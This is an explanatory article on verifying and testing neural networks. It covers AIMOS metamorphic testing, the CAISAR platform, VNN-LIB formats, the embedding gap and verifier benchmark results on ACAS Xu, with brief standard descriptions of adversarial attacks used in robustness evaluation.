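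### Testing with AIMOS

When no proof is available, engineers have to test the network, but they have no way to tell whether its answer is right for an image that nobody has labelled. Metamorphic testing compares two of the network's answers instead. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect, then checks that the answer changes as expected or stays the same. For example, dimming a photograph slightly should not change what the network recognises in it. AIMOS automates such tests.

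ACAS Xu has a symmetry to test. If an intruder approaches from the mirror-image direction, a left turn should become an equally strong right turn, and "clear of conflict" should remain the same. A tester can check this on as many mirrored pairs of encounters as time allows, without a table of correct answers.

If a pair breaks the symmetry, at least one of its answers is suspect, though the test doesn't show which. A pair that keeps the symmetry is weaker evidence, because both answers may be wrong in mirrored ways.

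Proving the symmetry would be better still, but until recently VNN-LIB, the standard format for giving properties to verifiers, could not express a comparison between two runs of the same network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can, and PyRAT's developers have added support for it, again using zonotopes to track how the two runs are related. In principle, engineers can now try to prove some of the relations they could previously only test.

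Lemesle, Aymeric Varasse, Chihani and Dominique Tachet presented an industrial application of AIMOS at the SAFECOMP workshops in 2023. This kind of test suits factories and vehicles, where the changes that matter are often large. A shift in lighting can alter every pixel by far more than the ε in a typical robustness proof. AIMOS can test such a shift directly, but only on the images the tester supplies.

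### Combining the methods

Proof and testing come together in a procedure for industrial users proposed in 2024 by Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*. Lemesle and Chihani are the other two authors. The procedure has three stages:

1. Engineers try to prove that the network is robust.
2. If the network is too complex or its inputs have too many dimensions, they attack it with adversarial examples instead.
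3. If the attacks succeed, they make the network more robust, through adversarial training or other defences.

The attacks in the second stage differ in what the attacker knows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires full access to the network. It repeatedly shifts the input slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, bringing it back within the allowed distance of the original after each step. An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate that direction by changing one input value at a time, which takes two queries per value, or about 300,000 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Practical versions therefore sample a few values at each step. The Boundary attack requires only the final label. It starts from a random image that the network labels differently and moves that image towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

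These attacks can miss counterexamples. The 2026 competition included networks whose designers had hidden counterexamples from attacks such as PGD. PyRAT found 7 of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

For the third stage, the paper describes three kinds of defence: adding noisy copies of the training data, changing the classifier or its training, and using a second network to generate attacks during training. One way to change the classifier is gradient masking, which hides the gradients that PGD uses. This looks like the weakest option because the Boundary attack doesn't need gradients, so a masked network could pass a PGD test without being any safer.

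The paper is a survey without experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well the whole procedure works. Khedher and colleagues leave industrial trials to future work and note that methods for time series, such as sensor readings, are less advanced. They also recommend attacking a network before spending time on a proof, which partly reverses the order of their own stages. This is sensible, since one successful attack shows that a proof is impossible, and PyRAT also searches for counterexamples before it starts its analysis.

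All these checks happen before the network goes into service, where it may receive inputs unlike any the engineers considered. If PARTICUL, the part detector in Chihani's slides, gives low confidence that the usual parts are present, the running system can treat the input as unfamiliar and switch to a fallback.

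## CAISAR, a common language for many verifiers

PyRAT is one of many tools for verifying machine learning. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) reports that research groups had produced, upgraded or abandoned more than 20 such tools in less than five years. The tools take different input formats and do well on different problems, so an engineer who wants to try several has to describe the same problem several times, and may then find the results hard to compare. Chihani and his co-authors built the CAISAR platform so that the engineer can describe the problem once and the platform translates it for each tool.

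Three years later, in *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), again including Chihani, also complained that few researchers had looked beyond local robustness, although verifiers had become much better at proving it. Even the winners of VNN-COMP could not check a property involving two networks at once, partly because users could not express one in the standard format.

### The limits of VNN-LIB

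VNN-LIB version 1.0 assumes a single network with one list of inputs and one list of outputs. The user can set lower and upper limits on each input and output, and require one output to be smaller than others. This is enough to express local robustness and the usual ACAS Xu properties. The user cannot require a compressed network to give nearly the same output as the original, because that property involves two networks. The user also cannot feed one network's output into another, or apply a network to a value computed from the inputs, such as x + ε.

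Even the properties that fit the format are awkward to write. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but a VNN-LIB file sets the limits for every pixel separately. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the file for an image of under 800 pixels has a couple of thousand lines. Verifiers search for an input that satisfies the file's conditions, so the user also has to negate the property by hand. Version 1.0 of the format did not define its syntax precisely, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that tool builders have implemented incompatible variants.

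### From WhyML to a single network

CAISAR's users write properties in WhyML, the language of Why3. Why3 is an established platform that turns a program and its specification into logical statements and passes them to many provers. Researchers have used it on software such as robot navigation and quantum programs. CAISAR adds networks, vectors and datasets to WhyML, so a user can load a network and a file of images and state a property for every image in the file.

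The team had also considered Frama-C, the platform for C programs that Chihani cites as a precedent. Its analysis scaled badly on simple problems, and a basic Python tool made for neural networks soon did better. This persuaded them that machine learning needed its own platform.

Existing verifiers can't read WhyML, so CAISAR evaluates as much of the specification as it can, for example by replacing a condition on a whole vector with one condition per element. If the rest contains operations that VNN-LIB can't express, CAISAR moves them into the network. This works because ONNX describes a network as a graph of operations, and an addition in a property is the same operation as an addition in a network.

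Alberti and colleagues give an example with two networks. The network nn₁ takes one number and nn₂ takes two, and each returns one number. The user wants to prove, for all x₀, x₁ and ε within given limits, that

*nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0*

VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express this. CAISAR builds a new network, nn₃, as follows:

1. The new network takes x₀, x₁ and ε as its inputs, and a selection operation picks out each of them.
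2. An addition computes x₁ + ε, and a copy of nn₁ computes nn₁(x₁).
3. A joining operation, called Concat in ONNX, puts these two results into one list, which goes into a copy of nn₂.
4. A second copy of nn₁ processes x₀, and a final addition produces the output.

The property is now

*nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0*

with the same limits on the three inputs. Since nn₃ computes exactly the left-hand side of the original inequality, a proof of one is a proof of the other. The new property has one network, limits on its inputs and a limit on its output, so it fits VNN-LIB. The CAISAR team released this feature in version 2.0, in June 2024.

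CAISAR needs the length of every vector in advance, and it doesn't directly support properties of the form "for every x there is a y". It also leaves out if-then-else conditions, because few verifiers accept the ONNX operation for them. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks in general. A verifier can't detect that the two copies of nn₁ are the same network, so it can't reuse results about one for the other, and the merged file is not the one that will run in the product. The user also has to trust the translation. Nobody could prove a translation into VNN-LIB 1.0 correct, because that version has no formal definition of what a file means.

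CAISAR can send the result to nine tools, including PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and three general SMT solvers. It can also use AIMOS for testing. In 2022 the team used AIMOS to check the mirror symmetry of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and found that between 89.7% and 99.8% of answers respected it, depending on the previous advisory. The user still has to choose which tool to run. In the 2022 paper, the team planned to automate that choice, and in 2025 it was still developing rules for doing so, based on which tools had succeeded on similar problems.

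### The embedding gap

The first ACAS Xu property concerns a distant, slow intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500.

The network doesn't use these units. Its designers normalised the values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, as is common in machine learning. For the scores, the mean is about 7.519 and the range about 373.950, so the limit becomes

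*(1500 − 7.519) / 373.950 ≈ 3.991*

The inputs need similar conversions. The files that come with Marabou, a widely used verifier, contain only the converted numbers, and an engineer who reads "3.991" can't easily tell whether it is right. If someone retrained the network with a range of 400, the same 3.991 would stand for a limit of about 1,604, and a verifier could prove the property without anyone noticing that the limit had changed.

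This difference between the property a user means and the property the verifier checks is the embedding gap. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it for any program that contains a network f. The program applies a function e to turn meaningful quantities into the network's input numbers, then runs f, then applies a function u to turn the output back into meaningful quantities. The verifier proves a property of f, but someone still has to show that this implies the right property of u(f(e(x))), and then of the whole program.

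Sometimes the conversion takes more than simple arithmetic. If an input can only be "no" or "yes", coded as 0 and 1, users often allow every number in between, because a strict either-or condition slows the verifier down. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

With CAISAR, the user writes e and u into the specification. CAISAR adds them to the graph, before and after the original network, and the limit stays at 1,500. The user can still enter the wrong mean or range, but a colleague can find the mistake by reading the specification.

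### The same ten properties, with and without conversion

Alberti and colleagues tested the cost of this on ten ACAS Xu properties. They ran each one with the numbers already normalised, and again with the conversion written into the specification. The table gives the results for PyRAT, for nnenum, another verifier, and for maraboupy, a Python interface to Marabou:

| Property | PyRAT, normalised | PyRAT, with conversion | maraboupy, normalised | maraboupy, with conversion | nnenum, normalised | nnenum, with conversion |
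|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved | timeout | proved | proved |
| 2 | proved, 19 s | proved, 38 s | proved | timeout | proved | crash |
| 3 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout | proved | proved |
| 4 | proved, 25 s | timeout | proved | counterexample | proved | proved |
| 5 | timeout | timeout | proved | counterexample | proved | proved |
| 6 | proved, 156 s | timeout | proved | timeout | proved | crash |
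| 7 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout | counterexample | crash |
| 8 | timeout | timeout | counterexample | timeout | counterexample | counterexample |
| 9 | proved, 61 s | timeout | proved | counterexample | proved | proved |
| 10 | proved, 13 s | timeout | counterexample | counterexample | proved | proved |

PyRAT proved six properties in the normalised form but only two with the conversion. Most of its timeouts came after about four minutes. Alberti and colleagues write that the conversion preserved PyRAT's outcome for every property, which is true only in the sense that the results with and without it never contradicted each other.

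The paper attributes the added difficulty to the way CAISAR writes the arithmetic. CAISAR takes the input list apart, processes each number separately and joins the results again, whereas verifiers work fastest on whole arrays. The arithmetic itself doesn't make the problem harder, since zonotopes handle subtraction and division by a constant exactly. A better translation might therefore recover much of the lost time. The normalised runs also don't show PyRAT at its best, given its perfect score on ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition.

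The results for maraboupy are more worrying. With the conversion, it reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, which have none. It did so only after CAISAR had rewritten the network, but nnenum proved the same three properties in their rewritten form, which suggests that the error is in maraboupy. On property 10, maraboupy reported a counterexample even to the normalised version, which PyRAT, nnenum and Marabou itself had all proved.

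Rounding may explain the error on property 10. CAISAR writes its numbers in double precision (64 bits), while the ACAS Xu networks use single precision (32 bits). Maraboupy gave warnings about its floating-point arithmetic during that run. The team also found that Marabou and maraboupy accept different sets of ONNX operations. Marabou couldn't run any of the rewritten properties because it doesn't support Concat. The team reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers.

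A false proof would be more dangerous because it is harder to detect. CAISAR helps by making it easy to check the same property with several verifiers. Their agreement is the strongest evidence when they use different methods, but it does little to rule out an error they all share. For example, many verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite two reasons to worry about this. Jia and Rinard devised a search for inputs that violate a supposedly proved property when the network runs with ordinary rounding. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier can't find if it ignores rounding. Rounding also depends on the order of operations, so a + (b + c) can differ slightly from (a + b) + c. ONNX doesn't fix that order, so the same file can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

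### Slower and inconclusive results

CAISAR also handles support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that compares an input with selected training examples. To recognise ten digits, such a classifier chooses between the two digits in each of the 45 possible pairs, then picks the digit chosen most often. CAISAR rewrites the whole calculation as a network graph so a network verifier can analyse it.

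Alberti and colleagues compared this route with SAVer, a tool for support vector machines, on ten robustness problems with handwritten digits. PyRAT, called through CAISAR, gave the same answers as SAVer, finding eight robust and two not. But it took about 20 seconds per problem, while SAVer took about 45 milliseconds, so the general method was roughly 450 times slower. SAVer is still the better choice for someone who needs to check only robustness, though Alberti and colleagues point out that it can check nothing else and no longer seems to be under active development.

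They also tried two properties of the kind that motivated the platform. The first chains two networks and requires the second to still predict a given label when each input to the first changes by up to 0.01. Within an hour, maraboupy returned "invalid", while nnenum and PyRAT timed out. Because maraboupy made errors on ACAS Xu, this result would need to be checked on the networks themselves. The second property requires the first outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs between 0 and 1. Every verifier timed out on it, even though each network has only five inputs.

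So CAISAR can express both properties, but the experiments include no proof of either. Alberti and colleagues say they want to encourage verifier builders to target such properties in future versions. They point to the history of ordinary software verification, which began with tools for simple properties and later produced platforms such as Why3.

The standard has since moved in that direction with version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A query can now involve several different networks and the values in their hidden layers, as well as two runs of one network. It can also declare that two networks are identical, or have the same structure but different weights, so that a verifier can reuse its results for one when it analyses the other. Version 2.0 defines the meaning of a query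 formally and lets the user specify the type of number, such as 32-bit floating point. Much of the 2025 complaint therefore applies only to version 1.0. Users may still prefer to write in a language like CAISAR's, because the new format cannot refer to a dataset or define a condition once and reuse it.

### DNNV, Vehicle and the case for better languages

DNNV, an earlier framework with a similar purpose, lets users run several verifiers on one network and property. Its language, DNNP, builds on Python. Cordeiro and colleagues note that DNNP lacks quantifiers and strong typing, which would catch some mistakes before verification starts. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that DNNV runs verifiers side by side, while CAISAR would make them work together, for example by having one tool divide the inputs into regions for another to analyse. At the time, though, CAISAR could only summarise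 which tools had succeeded and describe systems made of several models.

Vehicle is a closer competitor. Its types can include the size of an array, so it can reject an image of the wrong dimensions before calling a verifier. It can export a proved property to Agda, a proof assistant, where the user can rely on it in a proof about the rest of the program. It can also turn a specification into a training objective, so that the network learns to satisfy the property. But Vehicle supports far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

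This comparison comes from Cordeiro and colleagues, who include Daggitt and Ekaterina Komendantskaya from the Vehicle team and Julien Girard-Satabin and Augustin Lemesle from the CAISAR team at CEA List. They credit only Vehicle with language support for the embedding gap. That seems a little harsh on CAISAR, whose ACAS Xu example had included explicit conversions since June 2024. However, only Vehicle carries the result over to a proof about the surrounding program.

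Their larger argument is that verification has become a programming language problem. They name five things a verification system should have:

- a precise meaning for its specifications
- support for the embedding gap
- a link between the network it analyses and the code that runs
- proofs that an independent program can check
- a connection to training

No existing tool has all five, and α,β-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP repeatedly, has none. They would like a single language for training, specifying and proving, but admit that it would have to displace well-established tools and that checking such rich specifications is still slow. As a more realistic first step, they propose a compiler that connects existing tools through precisely defined interfaces, much as Why3 does for ordinary software.

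The false counterexamples from maraboupy support this argument, since precise interfaces would make such errors easier to trace. But the argument has limits, as the timeouts show. A better language lets an engineer ask about two networks, but getting an answer in time still depends largely on the verifier's algorithm.

### Users and the latest versions

CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* lists two academic users of CAISAR, the Technical University of Dortmund and the Lab for AI Verification in Edinburgh. Partners in Confiance.ai and DeepGreen have also used it, including Renault, which used it for weld inspection. CAISAR is open source, but most of the industrial cases are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped in them.

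Version 5.0 appeared in December 2025. According to the change log in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), its main addition is support for robustness properties over a whole input domain. CAISAR (2025) announced them as "confidence-based properties". The idea came from Anagha Athavale and colleagues, and CEA had earlier offered an internship project on it in *Confidence-based safety properties in CAISAR*. Version 6.0 is now available through OCaml's *package caisar*.

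Local robustness cannot be extended to the whole domain simply by requiring that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, because no useful classifier can meet that requirement. If a network labels one image "cat" and another "dog", the first can be changed into the second in steps no larger than ε, and at least one of those steps must change the label.

A confidence-based property allows the label to change where the network is unsure. With conf for the network's confidence in its answer and κ for a chosen threshold, it has this form:

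*for all x and x′ in X, if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′)*

One proof would then cover photographs that nobody has taken yet. Whenever the network's confidence exceeds κ, its user knows that no change of up to ε in the input would alter the answer. As with local robustness, the answer may still be wrong, and a network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the property trivially. The property is also difficult to prove because the formula compares two runs of the network, and both inputs can range over the whole domain. A verifier therefore has to handle twice as many input variables as the network has.
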